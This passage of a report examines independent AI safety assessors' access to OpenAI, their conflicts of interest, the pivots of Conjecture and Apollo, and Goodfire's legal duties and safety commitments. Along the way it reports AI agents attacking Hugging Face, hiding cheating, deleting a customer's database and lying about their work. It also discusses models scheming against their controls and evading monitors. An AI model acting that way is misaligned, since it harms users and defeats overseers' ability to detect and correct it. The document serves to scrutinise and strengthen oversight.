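Training with interpretability could undermine auditing, another of Ho's early aims. Tests for scheming are most useful on models whose training hasn't touched the features the tests measure. If Goodfire persuades developers to train with interpretability, it will make its own auditing harder, or at least will need better auditing tools than it has now. The founding texts promised both uses without discussing how one might undermine the other, though McGrath's essay, to his credit, does discuss it.

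Intentional design also gives Goodfire more influence over how capable models become. McGrath expects methods that learn from fewer examples to save developers computing power. Those savings would help sell safer training but could also speed up AI development. He wrote that Goodfire isn't trying to build superintelligence or AI that improves itself, and that its scientific aims don't require general superintelligence. This is more modest than the "superintelligent AI" ambition on its 2025 About page.

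So far, Goodfire's public message may have changed more than its research. Balsam said that the vast majority of its research effort still went into analyzing models' internals and only a small amount into steering their training, though he expected that amount to grow. One possible direction is the technique Goodfire announced in November 2026, which reduced cheating in small language models. Cheating is much closer to deception than getting a date wrong is, and a web search can't catch an agent that hides its cheating well, because the agent leaves no false statement to check.

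## Can these organisations independently assess the AI developers they work with?

To catch a coding agent that hides its cheating, outside researchers would need some of the access the developer has, such as access to the agent's activations, its training records and the staff who trained it. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to give four organisations, including Goodfire and Transluce, part of that access. But OpenAI decides how much they see, and researchers who depend on a company's goodwill may find it harder to criticise it.

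OpenAI agreed to host independent evaluators under pressure. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic pledged to host independent evaluators with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised on 12 September to do the same. Anthropic reached an agreement with METR in October, and OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. At about the same time, California sued OpenAI. According to ITPro, the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face attack one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

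### What the four organisations will do

Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, according to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. They will check whether training rewarded such behaviour, whether tests can provoke it, and whether it has happened while OpenAI's staff were using the models. They will also check whether the reasoning behind such an attempt would be detectable. If it wouldn't be, finding no attempts in OpenAI's records would be very weak evidence that there were none.

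METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far. It can choose what to investigate within that run, using saved copies of the model, transcripts and monitoring records. METR had proposed a broader scope in October, and OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that the agreed scope was "less expansive". The two organisations were still negotiating a separate assessment of OpenAI's monitoring.

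Transluce will study OpenAI's tests more than its models. It wants to know how well the alignment evaluations OpenAI runs after training capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking. Transluce is suited to this work because it has already used Docent to find benchmarks that made models look safer or more capable than they were.

Goodfire will send interpretability researchers, who will use its platform to monitor training runs, find the causes of unwanted behaviour and improve alignment. The table compares Goodfire's terms with those in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

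| | Goodfire | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Monitor training, debug unwanted behaviour, improve alignment | Review the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment evaluations |
| Length | No end date reported | Six weeks from early December 2026, with about eight more intended in early 2027 |
| Access | "Deep access" to internal models and systems | A handful of models, at least one of them internal-only; raw chains of thought; selected evaluations; transcripts; safety documents |
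| Main readers | OpenAI's researchers | OpenAI, its board's safety committee and the public |
| Publication | Lessons and findings as the work progresses | A report that Transluce controls, after redactions, with nothing on internal-only models |
| Payment from OpenAI | Unclear | None, though OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |

A six-week pilot that starts in early December runs through Christmas and New Year, so Transluce's team will probably get closer to five working weeks. That is still far more time than the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had. According to Mother Jones, they got six days on site over three visits and had so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a person's. Transluce can bring some of its own tools, including Docent, which was built for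 this problem.

The intended follow-up may matter more than the pilot. In early 2027 Transluce hopes to see how OpenAI uses its evaluations when deciding whether to release a model, a process outsiders rarely observe. But the two organisations haven't settled the details.

### How much OpenAI controls

OpenAI must approve each member of Transluce's team and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. It decides whether to grant requests for more access. It will also see the report before publication and can ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information.

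The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. If OpenAI's evaluations missed 2% of deceptive answers from a released model and 20% from an unreleased one, Transluce could tell the public only about the 2%. OpenAI says its first assessments focus on models during training and internal use, when a model is least likely to be public. Transluce will give its complete findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, so a body with authority over the company would learn of the 20%, but it might not act on it.

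Transluce has won some useful protections. It keeps editorial control of the report and can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions. It can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the committee. It will also publish a list of the access it requested and what OpenAI refused, which is probably the best protection because any refusal will be public. However, Transluce can only request things it knows about.

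Employees could fill that gap by telling assessors where to look, as Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a report from NPR. She said that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages.

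Under its terms with OpenAI, Apollo's researchers may speak freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches them, they have to involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Suppose an approved engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a week. Apollo can publish that only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, such as from the monitor's logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

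OpenAI can also withhold information for security, intellectual property or technical reasons, but it has agreed not to hide data just because they are unfavourable, according to Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026). These rules are sensible for a company acting in good faith, but they depend on the engineer being willing to talk. OpenAI had recently fired three safety employees, including Tomek Korbak, who had been the technical contact for the outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack. Whatever the reasons for the firings, other employees may now be more careful about what they tell assessors.

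### Did OpenAI keep Altman's promise?

Transluce says its access isn't comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. METR had said in October that such access should ideally let outside researchers use the same code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions, including the code that trains the models.

Korbak called Altman's pledge "an awkward overpromise that the company wants to quietly walk back". Mikita Balesni, another of the three, said that before he left he had seen outside auditors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked his colleagues why those conversations were happening at all, given Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Both men have reason to be angry with OpenAI, but Transluce's terms support their main point. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation is suing OpenAI, also criticised the terms.

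Mowshowitz was more positive, writing on thezvi that OpenAI had chosen four good organisations and that people should be happy the pilots were happening at all. But he added that none of them will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job. For example, OpenAI might promise to pause training when a monitor reports a certain kind of behaviour. Apollo could discover that a model misbehaved in that way, but none of the four is assigned to check whether OpenAI then paused.

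OpenAI answered that it was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, which it chose because they matter most for checking its safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expects to deepen these relationships over time. She also said assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list.

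Some of the limits are reasonable, because a developer's Slack contains trade secrets and personal matters, and people who have worked inside one developer may later work inside its rivals. But these are reasons not to promise employee-like access, and Altman promised it. The lack of standards is also a weak excuse, because METR had published its proposal a month earlier and the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard was almost a year old. Transluce plans to describe its own conditions in that standard's terms, so readers can see where those conditions fall short of it.

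### Supplier, adviser or auditor?

OpenAI calls all four organisations assessors, but an outside organisation can do at least three jobs for a developer. A conflict of interest that is harmless in one job can disqualify the organisation from another.

A supplier wants to sell its tool to the developer, and it can sell to the developer's rivals too. This commercial interest does little harm as long as the developer can test the tool against simpler ones. The main dangers are that the supplier exaggerates what the tool can do, or that customers take the purchase as proof that the developer's models are safe.

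An adviser works for the developer, finds problems and helps to fix them. The developer can pay the adviser and keep the findings private. The adviser needs to be honest with the developer and keep its secrets, but it doesn't need to be independent. It is therefore a concern if a competitor of the developer owns a stake in the adviser, or if the adviser is tempted to play down a problem to win more work.

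Governments, customers and the public rely on an auditor to tell them whether the developer's claims are true, because they can't check for themselves. The auditor therefore has to choose its own questions and be free to publish unwelcome answers, and it shouldn't gain or lose money depending on what it finds. It also shouldn't audit its own work. If the company that installed the retailer's address probe later had to certify that the website never leaks addresses, every leak it found would be evidence against its own product. American law bars accounting firms from keeping the books of public companies they audit for much the same reason.

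In this arrangement, Goodfire advises OpenAI using its own product. Mowshowitz thought the arrangement looked a lot like contract work. The main readers of Goodfire's findings can act on them, and its task includes improving the models. If OpenAI later asked Goodfire to certify a model it had helped to debug, Goodfire would be in the same position as the company that installed the address probe.

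Advising may still do more for safety than auditing would. If Goodfire notices that a training run is teaching a model to cheat, OpenAI's researchers can correct the run that week, whereas an auditor's report might appear months after the model's release. Advising is also the most direct way yet for one of Goodfire's tools to change how a leading developer trains its models. But outsiders may never know whether the advice worked. Goodfire says it will publish lessons and findings, but it would be much more awkward to publish that it had warned OpenAI and OpenAI had carried on than to publish a new method for spotting cheating.

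Transluce is much closer to being an auditor. It takes no payment from OpenAI for the pilot, controls its report and will publish the conditions under which it worked. But OpenAI decides which models and evaluations Transluce sees. The pilot could therefore show how well those evaluations work on those models, but not that OpenAI's models are safe.

Transluce also has a conflict of interest as a supplier. It says Anthropic used Docent in the safety analysis for Claude 4. If Transluce audited an analysis of that kind, it would partly be judging its own tool, and an audit that used Docent might well miss whatever Docent missed the first time. Transluce could reduce the problem by using different tools or asking another evaluator to repeat part of the work.

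### OpenAI's interest in buying Goodfire

The acquisition talks complicate Goodfire's position. OpenAI leaders including Altman spoke with the company several times over the summer, according to The Information. Goodfire reportedly expected to be worth more as an independent supplier to several developers.

This is one outlet's account of private talks. IT之家 and Mowshowitz repeated it without independently confirming it. The price and Goodfire's reasons are therefore much less certain than the November agreement, which both companies announced.

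If the account is right, Goodfire turned down a deal that would have made it part of OpenAI and probably ended its work for other developers. That is good for its independence, even if the reported motive was commercial. But Goodfire may accept a better offer later, and the possibility of a sale could influence it more than any fee. If OpenAI paid Goodfire $10 million a year, and publishing a damaging finding lowered the chance of a later $5 billion sale by one percentage point, the finding would cost Goodfire's shareholders $50 million on average, or five years of fees. Goodfire's status as a public benefit corporation gives its directors some room to consider more than shareholders' returns, but an auditor should avoid the situation altogether.

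The money is the less important part of Anthropic's investment in Goodfire. Anthropic reportedly put in $1 million in 2025, about 2% of a $50 million round. If that round bought a fifth of the company, Anthropic's share would have been 0.4%, falling to about 0.35% after the third round. At a $5 billion valuation, that share would be worth nearly $18 million, which is very little for a company of Anthropic's size.

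Anthropic's stake in Goodfire matters more now that Goodfire is studying unreleased models from OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors. OpenAI knew about the stake and went ahead, which is a reasonable choice for a client hiring an adviser, but members of the public couldn't make that choice if they were relying on Goodfire as an auditor. Anthropic would benefit if Goodfire judged OpenAI harshly and would be hurt if Goodfire judged Anthropic harshly. Goodfire could fix this fairly cheaply by buying back the shares, or it could leave public comparisons between the two developers to others. OpenAI's protocols for the assessments do cover conflict disclosures and "cool off periods".

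### Who pays for the assessments?

OpenAI has paid for some outside testing. OpenAI's *strengthening safety with external testing*, published in November 2025, describes how it had given outside organisations early access to models since GPT-4. A summary by the marketing agency Stan Ventures reports that OpenAI offered assessors either funding or cheaper computing, and that payment never depended on whether the results were good. That rule removes the most obvious incentive to report good results, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to be lenient.

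Transluce avoids this problem by working for free, so its donors pay for the staff. Money is interchangeable within an organisation, so each donor's share of that cost can be roughly estimated from their share of total funding. If the pilot cost Transluce $300,000 in staff time and its funding looked the same as in 2025, people who worked at OpenAI's rival Anthropic would pay for about $96,000 of OpenAI's assessment, and people who worked at OpenAI would pay for about $18,000.

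The donations are unconditional, but if they had any influence, they would probably make Transluce a little harsher on OpenAI than on Anthropic. When Transluce publishes findings about a model, it discloses any funding from that model's developer, the developer's immediate competitors, or the employees of either. It owns no shares in AI developers, and it bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems. This minimum rule would still let someone who owns Anthropic shares evaluate OpenAI, but staff must report potential conflicts and Transluce can take them off the work.

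### Would many customers protect independence better than donors?

Goodfire's reported plan to sell to several developers suggests another way to stay independent. A company with fifty equal customers loses 2% of its revenue when one leaves, so it can risk displeasing any of them. Anthropic employees provided 32% of Transluce's 2025 revenue. Each would decide separately whether to stop giving, but they might all stop in response to the same report.

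Having many customers protects a company's independence most when those customers have different interests. Rakuten and Mayo Clinic don't care whether Goodfire embarrasses OpenAI, so their money makes Goodfire freer to do so. The leading AI developers compete with one another, but none of them wants to give access to a company known for publishing damaging reports about its clients. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis. Their many paying customers all wanted high ratings and could switch agencies, and the agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that later failed.

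Donors don't have that interest, so they are better funders for an auditor than customers are. But assessors need access most of all, and neither customers nor donors can supply it. For a small lab that wants to study the most powerful models, the follow-up in early 2027 is probably worth more than a fee, so OpenAI could reward a mild report or punish a harsh one without using money.

The developer would lose much of that power if someone else chose the assessor. For example, developers could pay into a common fund that a public body would use to appoint assessors on terms it set. OpenAI hasn't agreed to anything of the kind. It says its assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that leading AI companies signed in September 2026.

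Until that changes, an assessor's best protection is work it could continue if the developer shut it out. Goodfire could still study open-weight models. Transluce says it will keep investigating agents on the public internet, because embedded assessments can't replace other kinds of public scrutiny.

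## What became of other firms that made the same bet?

Conjecture and Apollo Research both set out to make AI safer partly by looking inside models, and both thought they might one day sell interpretability tools. Neither has built its business on them. Conjecture offers AI automation to large companies. Apollo, one of the four organisations OpenAI has given access to, sells a monitor that reads coding agents' logs rather than their activations.

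### Conjecture

Conjecture launched in London in April 2022, about two years before Goodfire. Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Gabriel Alfour founded it, and most of the early team came from EleutherAI, a group that had trained open language models. Conjecture (2022) gave much the same reasons for being a company as Ho later did. Products would let it raise money quickly, and appealing to more investors would make it easier to pick ones who supported its mission. Its backers included Stripe founders Patrick and John Collison and Sam Bankman-Fried, who ran the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. The founders kept complete control.

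One of Conjecture's first research directions was interpretability that could scale to models with many billions of parameters. One suggestion was to train a language model to label neurons, which is close to what Transluce did in 2024. Answering questions on LessWrong, Conjecture said its product might be an API with useful models, "interpretability tools or services", or something else. It didn't intend to push the frontier of AI capabilities, and didn't think it would need to do so to make a profit.

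Conjecture also had a head start on the method behind Goodfire's Ember. Lee Sharkey worked there on sparse autoencoders as a solution to superposition, according to *Lee Sharkey*, his profile at MATS, a training programme for safety researchers. But Conjecture's first product, Verbalize, released in early 2023, turned speech into text and had no obvious connection to interpretability. Sharkey had left by May 2023, a year and a half before Ember launched.

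Conjecture then turned to the approach described in its *Cognitive Emulation*, in which an AI system solves a task by following the reasoning processes people use, with those processes made explicit. For the retailer, this might mean separate steps that find the order, check who is asking, decide whether that person may see the address, and write the reply. Staff could review each step, and engineers wouldn't have to search for the steps in a model's activations because somebody had designed them. However, a language model that nobody can interpret might still carry out each step.

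Conjecture offers businesses custom automation and an API, and advertises reliability, oversight and trust. It has also described building its own "suite of state of the art LLMs", which seems at odds with its 2022 statement about capabilities, although companies use "state of the art" loosely. Built In's *Conjecture*, a profile on a jobs site, gives an undated figure of 17 employees, which is not evidence of the rapid growth the founders hoped going commercial would bring.

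Conjecture says it was founded to solve the problem of keeping advanced AI under human control, and that its method has changed but its aim has not. Its newer method, Cognitive Emulation, might matter more than most interpretability research if it worked for very powerful systems. Customers' experience can't show whether it would, because a firm that uses it to process invoices learns only whether the invoices come out right. Safety is now a selling point of the automation rather than something customers buy separately.

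### Apollo's two arms

Apollo Research announced itself in May 2023 as an organisation for detecting deception in AI models. Its founders thought interpretability wasn't yet good enough to use on the most advanced models, so they planned for one team to develop interpretability methods and another to test models' behaviour, and hoped to combine the two eventually. Apollo planned to scale up its interpretability experiments and "fail fast", so that it could either commit further to the work or stop.

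Apollo Research began under the fiscal sponsorship of Rethink Priorities, an existing charity that provided the new project's legal home. *Apollo Research — Startup Funding* records a grant from Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving. Apollo still had a $1.4 million gap in its first-year budget. It considered selling audits, red-teaming and interpretability tools, but was wary of the "potentially misaligned incentives" that would follow. It said that, ideally, donors or governments would pay for everything.

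Apollo Research's behavioural team had more visible success than its interpretability team. Apollo tested OpenAI's o1 before its release in 2024 and published what it calls the first evidence that frontier models can scheme when their instructions give them a reason to. The interpretability team was still posting work in April 2025, but some of its main researchers left that year. *About Apollo*, which covers the organisation's history from 2023 to 2026, doesn't mention interpretability.

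### Apollo becomes a company

Apollo Research planned to leave its sponsor after six to twelve months but took about two and a half years. In January 2026, it announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation because, as a nonprofit, it couldn't meet the growing demand for its work (Apollo Research, 2026). Carol notes that Elicit, which makes an AI research assistant, gave the same reason when it made this change.

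Apollo's new company bought the nonprofit's intellectual property at a price set by an outside valuer. Donors had paid for that research, and without the sale its value would have passed to investors for nothing. Apollo also reserved the third and sixth seats on its board for "mission directors", who are independent of the company and its funders and are allowed to put the mission first. The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher known for his AI forecasts. Mission directors have a say in decisions but no veto, because the other directors can outvote them whether they hold one of three seats or two of six. The seed round was still oversubscribed. Apollo named its investors, led by the venture firm 50Y, but did not disclose the amount raised.

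Its first product was Watcher. According to Apollo Research's *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026), Watcher analyses what agents do and looks for more than twenty kinds of failure, including deception, dangerous code and ignored instructions. The networking company Tailscale collects the logs from all of a customer's agents, and Watcher flags the problems. Developers can watch their agents live, and security staff can search past sessions. By late 2026, Apollo Research said Watcher was monitoring trillions of tokens a month. At 100,000 tokens a session, each trillion would be ten million sessions. That is a lot of use for a product less than a year old, but one large customer could account for most of it, and the figure doesn't show how often anyone acted on a warning.

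Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, explained the decision in *The case for AGI safety products* (2026). He had warned in 2023 about the pull of profit, and he still thought a safety product was "an actively bad idea" if market incentives conflicted with reducing extreme risks. But he now believed that market incentives sometimes favored reducing those risks.

His argument depends on lessons transferring from today's models to later ones, and from common problems to rare ones. He expects the systems that automate AI research to be scaled-up versions of current models, so what works now should still be useful. He calls this assumption "very load-bearing" and says anyone who rejects it should reject safety products too. Since late 2024, models have shown mild versions of failures that researchers had predicted, such as scheming and reward hacking, and ordinary users have started to encounter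 them. One coding agent deleted a customer's database. A company can learn from thousands of such cases and apply the lessons to the few that would be catastrophic.

A commenter who was also thinking of building monitors worried that such tools would mostly make AI more reliable for business, which AI companies would do anyway. Hobbhahn accepted that good monitors might make AI products more useful, but thought they were unlikely to speed up development of the most advanced models, which hundreds of people already work on full-time. He admitted that his case for monitoring had "not yet been verified in practice".

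When it was founded in 2023, Apollo expected sufficiently capable models to fool every test of their behaviour, so it argued that evaluators would need some access to the models' internals. In 2026 it was still calling for evaluators to get deeper access. Sufficiently capable models should also be able to fool a monitor that reads only logs, as Watcher does. It may therefore work well on today's agents but fail on the more capable ones Apollo was founded to worry about. Apollo would then need something like the interpretability research it stopped doing.

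### Did customers cause the change?

Both firms moved away from interpretability and towards things that businesses buy, which looks like the drift Hobbhahn described. But interpretability might have been less useful than they hoped, in which case they would have moved anyway.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team makes a good comparison because, although it is part of a commercial company, it doesn't sell interpretability or have investors of its own to please. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* says the team spent a year moving away from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer whole models. It now picks problems that matter for safety and measures progress on tasks with a checkable result. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) pointed to Anthropic's work on a Claude Sonnet model that recognised when it was being tested, where simple steering worked better than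 complicated methods.

| | Conjecture | Apollo Research | Google DeepMind's interpretability team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original plan | Interpretability for very large models, among other research | Interpretability and tests of behaviour | Reverse-engineering models |
| Legal form | Company controlled by its founders | Sponsored nonprofit, then PBC from 2026 | Part of Google |
| Money | Venture capital | Donations, then investors as well | Google |
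| First product | Verbalize, speech to text (2023) | Watcher, agent monitoring (2026) | None of its own |
| Latest offer | Custom automation and an API | Watcher, plus assessments for AI developers | None of its own |
| Reason for the change | Says control was always the aim | Needed scale to meet demand | Simple methods did better on checkable tasks |
| Place of safety | A selling point | The main product | The purpose of the research |

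The dates also make revenue less likely to be the main cause at Apollo. Its interpretability researchers were leaving by the middle of 2025, before it announced its investors in January 2026 and Watcher in February. The gap is small, and Hobbhahn says Apollo spent much of 2025 considering whether product incentives would fit its mission, so commercial plans may have influenced who stayed. But Apollo had said two years earlier that it would cut its losses if interpretability didn't scale, and it had better results from behavioural tests.

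Apollo's next change of course also had a research reason. Apollo Research said in its *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) that testing current models for scheming had become its second priority, because such tests can't predict what the next generation will do. It now mainly studies how scheming might arise as developers train models on longer tasks, work that seems hard to sell to customers.

The market explains what Apollo built better than it explains what Apollo stopped doing. DeepMind's team found simpler uses for activations, and Google's products use probes, whereas Apollo chose to work with logs. Companies that rent the models behind their coding agents have only the logs, which probably helped Docent too. Goodfire, by contrast, has kept selling interpretability, mostly to customers who train or run models themselves.

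What customers can see therefore seems to predict whether a firm keeps selling interpretability, but whether safety remains its product seems to depend on the problems those customers have. Watcher's buyers have agents that lie about their work or exceed their instructions, which are small versions of what Apollo fears. Conjecture's buyers want tasks done reliably, and a program with clear steps can provide that without anyone learning more about deception.

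Hobbhahn's examples fit this pattern. He listed seven companies and tools that he considered safety products, including Apollo's, and described only Goodfire as selling mechanistic interpretability. The others covered areas such as security testing, insurance and analysing agents' behaviour.

Conjecture's change is harder to explain. Its founders kept control, so investors couldn't have outvoted them, but a shortage of money could still have influenced their decision. FTX, the company run by one of Conjecture's early backers, collapsed seven months after Conjecture launched, though any effect on Conjecture is speculation. The founders may equally have turned to Cognitive Emulation because they judged that building a system people can understand is easier than interpreting one they can't. They also chose to keep research private by default, so outsiders are less likely to learn the reason.

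Conjecture is also a weak test of a commenter's advice to Hobbhahn that founders should find any product that sells, grow, and return to safety with more money and staff. Conjecture took a step of that kind by selling transcription software, and three years later it still seems to have been small. It may have picked a poor product, since good speech recognition was already available for free.

### Where the interpretability work went

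The research that Conjecture and Apollo gave up didn't stop. At Apollo, Sharkey had moved from splitting up activations to splitting up the parameters themselves. His method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, looks for parts *P* that add up to the network's original parameters *θ*:

*θ* ≈ *P₁* + *P₂* + … + *Pₙ*

Training favours parts that are simple and rarely needed. For any one input, the network should give nearly the same output using only a few of them. In the retailer's model, one part might hold what the model uses to recall addresses, and an engineer could check that the model didn't need it to answer a question about opening hours. An SAE shows which concepts are present as a model runs, whereas this method aims to find the parts of the model that act on them.

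Sharkey published the method in January 2025 through Apollo. That June, Filan (2025) introduced him in *41*, a podcast interview about the work, as a Goodfire researcher who had recently left Apollo. Sharkey's list of forum posts includes an improved version of the method from later that month and a paper on language models' parameters, which Goodfire published in May 2026. His former colleague Stefan Heimersheim, who had worked on parameter decomposition and on detecting deception, went to the nonprofit FAR.AI and then to Google DeepMind, according to his FAR.AI profile, *Stefan Heimersheim*.

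Sharkey's career is decent evidence for Ho's view that investors can support research that would otherwise struggle for money. The work reached language models only at a third employer, which had far more capital and a business built on interpretability. His career also weakens the claim that research results alone drove Apollo's change, because this line of work was still making progress when Apollo let it go to an organisation with more reason to pay for it.

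### How much two firms can show

Two firms, Conjecture and Apollo, are too few to show how often such firms change course. If each firm had only a 16% chance of leaving interpretability, two picked at random would both leave about 2.5% of the time (0.16²), which is unlikely but possible. The fact that both left is therefore compatible with almost any rate above 16%. The two cases also aren't independent, because Sharkey worked at both firms, and people at both read the same forums and saw the same disappointing results with SAEs. The evidence for a link between customers and products is weaker still, because the link was inferred from these cases and hasn't been tested on others.

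Firms that failed are also missing, because a startup that can't renew its pilot contracts usually lets its website lapse, and its founders rarely publish an explanation. Suppose ten firms make this bet, six close, and three of the four survivors still work on safety. Someone who counts only the firms with working websites would find that 75% had kept to their purpose, when the figure for all ten is 30%.

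## What holds Goodfire to its safety commitments, and has it kept them?

Conjecture and Apollo changed course without needing outside permission, and Goodfire could probably do the same. Goodfire is a public benefit corporation, so its directors have a legal duty to consider more than profit, but that duty is weak. The company also published a list of safety commitments in December 2024, the month Ember launched, and has kept only some of them.

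### What the law requires

Goodfire is probably a Delaware company. Its *Terms of Use* (2024) and later customer contracts are governed by Delaware law, and most American startups that take venture capital incorporate there. However, a company formed in another state could also choose Delaware law for its contracts.

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 1 August 2013, according to *Public Benefit Corporations*, part of an H2O online legal casebook. Under the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, directors must balance the stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the specific public benefit named in its charter. For Goodfire, the people affected might include Rakuten's customers, whose messages its filter scans.

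The benefit can be almost anything that helps people other than the stockholders, including artistic, medical, scientific and technological benefits. The wording of the charter therefore matters a great deal, but Goodfire's announcements don't quote it. The closest public text is the 2024 press release carried by 01net, which describes Goodfire as "dedicated to advancing humanity's understanding of advanced AI systems" and lists mitigating catastrophic risks as an aim. If the charter names only advancing understanding, looking for signs of Alzheimer's disease in Pleiades would serve it as well as looking for deception in a language model. If it names catastrophic risk, the directors have to weigh that risk when they decide how to use their researchers. Delaware companies file their charters with the state, so an outsider could check by ordering a copy.

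The law lets Goodfire's directors put safety first but rarely requires them to. Suppose a customer offered the company $20 million to train a powerful model against a deception probe, which Balsam says nobody should do yet. The directors could refuse, and stockholders who wanted the money would have a hard time suing them, because the law requires directors to weigh other things against profit. But the directors could also accept. They would meet their duty if they were well informed, had no conflict of interest (owning shares in the company doesn't count as one by itself), and made a decision that some person of sound judgment would approve.

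Only stockholders who together own at least 2% of the company's shares can sue to enforce the balancing duty. At Goodfire's valuation of $1.25 billion, 2% is worth about $25 million. The investors who led its funding rounds almost certainly own that much, but Anthropic, with a stake of perhaps 0.35%, would need other stockholders to join it. Customers and the public can't sue, because the company's public benefit purpose doesn't give directors a duty to them. Enforcement therefore depends mostly on investors who would lose money if the directors gave the public benefit too much weight.

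Even a successful lawsuit probably wouldn't cost the directors anything personally. Delaware lets companies shield directors from paying damages, except for wrongs such as disloyalty or bad faith. Failing to balance the interests properly doesn't count as either if the director has no conflict of interest, unless the charter provides otherwise.

A public benefit corporation must also give its stockholders a statement at least every two years covering the board's objectives for the public benefit, the standards it uses to measure progress, the facts about that progress, and its assessment of how well the company has done. Goodfire was already calling itself a public benefit corporation in August 2024, so its first statement should have been due by about August 2026. It doesn't appear to have published one, and it doesn't have to unless its charter or bylaws require it. Nobody outside the company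 has to verify the contents either. A published statement might show outsiders how Goodfire divides its effort between safety and scientific work.

The company also has to tell anyone who receives newly issued shares that it is a public benefit corporation, because its name doesn't include those words or the initials. It doesn't have to tell customers. *AI Needs Interpretability*, a page by Salesforce Ventures, one of Goodfire's 2026 investors, still describes the company as a public benefit corporation.

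### What the legal form doesn't prevent

Delaware used to make it harder for a company to abandon its public benefit. The Delaware General Assembly's original act gave stockholders appraisal rights, which let them ask a court to set a fair price for their shares, when the company made certain changes to its charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) still had a section on the votes required for some amendments and mergers, but that section now covers only mergers involving certain nonprofits. A company that wants to drop its public benefit, or sell itself to a buyer without one, now generally follows the same rules as any other company, which usually require approval by the board and by a majority of the shares.

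If OpenAI made Goodfire a better offer, the directors could therefore turn it down for the sake of the public benefit, but they could also recommend it. The law would also let Goodfire stop selling monitors and sell only tools for training more capable models, provided its directors considered the public benefit first.

Companies can add stronger protections themselves. A charter can require the company to publish its statements or have an outside body certify its progress. Companies can also reserve board seats for mission directors, as Apollo did. Goodfire doesn't appear to have announced anything similar.

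A customer would struggle to hold Goodfire to a promise in a blog post, because its *Master Services Agreement* and its terms for Silico both state that the written contract and its order forms are the entire agreement. In the services agreement, Goodfire does promise not to use customers' data to train general-purpose models. It could write safety promises into its contracts in the same way, and customers could then enforce them.

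Staff may be a better safeguard than the charter. Interpretability researchers are scarce, so Goodfire couldn't easily replace people who left because they thought it had abandoned its purpose. But employees of a fast-growing startup usually own shares or options, which give them a reason to stay. They would also have to notice that the company had abandoned its purpose, which is easier if it has made specific commitments.

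### The commitments of December 2024

McGrath published *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire* on 23 December 2024. In it, Goodfire described safety as "fundamental to our mission", set out three measures it had taken before releasing Ember, and promised to do more as its technology developed. The table lists the six most specific commitments and the status of each.

| Commitment | Public record to late 2026 | Verdict |
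|---|---|---|
| Remove harmful features from Ember | Goodfire closed Ember in February 2026 | Lapsed |
| Filter what users send and what models return | Silico has its own guardrails | Replaced |
| Let safety researchers request the features it had filtered out | Free SAEs, then grants for access to Silico | Replaced |
| Carry out regular safety audits | One security audit | Impossible to check |
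| Communicate openly about safety measures | One post, then a partial account in an interview | Mostly lapsed |
| Work with the AI safety community | Red-teaming, a fellowship, free SAEs and grants | Kept |

Goodfire's commitment to moderate Ember's features lapsed because it no longer runs the product, so it hasn't necessarily broken that commitment. It matters more whether the replacement measures are as good as the old ones, since Silico can do far more than Ember could.

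### Misuse controls on Ember and Silico

Ember let customers strengthen features inside a model, which would have made harmful features easy to misuse. Goodfire said it had removed features associated with dangerous content, explicit material and malicious behaviour. It also monitored and filtered users' messages and the models' replies. It didn't say how many features it had removed or how well the filters worked.

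Eighteen days after publishing the commitments, Goodfire released its SAEs for both Llama models. Anyone who downloads an SAE can run it on their own computer, where Goodfire's filters don't apply. If the released SAEs still contained the features missing from Ember, a capable engineer could have amplified them. If Goodfire had deleted those features, the engineer could still have found a similar direction by collecting examples of the harmful behaviour, as someone training a probe would.

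The release still seems reasonable. Meta had already published the Llama models, and fine-tuning can remove such a model's refusals without an SAE. Safety researchers also gained a tool they could study without asking Goodfire's permission. But feature moderation had limited only what people could do on Goodfire's own servers, so it was a modest safeguard even while Ember was running.

Silico needs stronger controls because its agent can run long experiments on clusters of powerful chips. In August 2026, Balsam told The Cognitive Revolution that Goodfire adds its own guardrails, including LLM judges and activation monitors, to those of the companies that supply Silico's models. At the time, Silico offered only models from OpenAI and Anthropic. These apparently run the agent, since customers can use Silico to study open-weight models. Balsam also said that anyone who wanted to use Silico for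 cybersecurity research would have to talk to Goodfire first.

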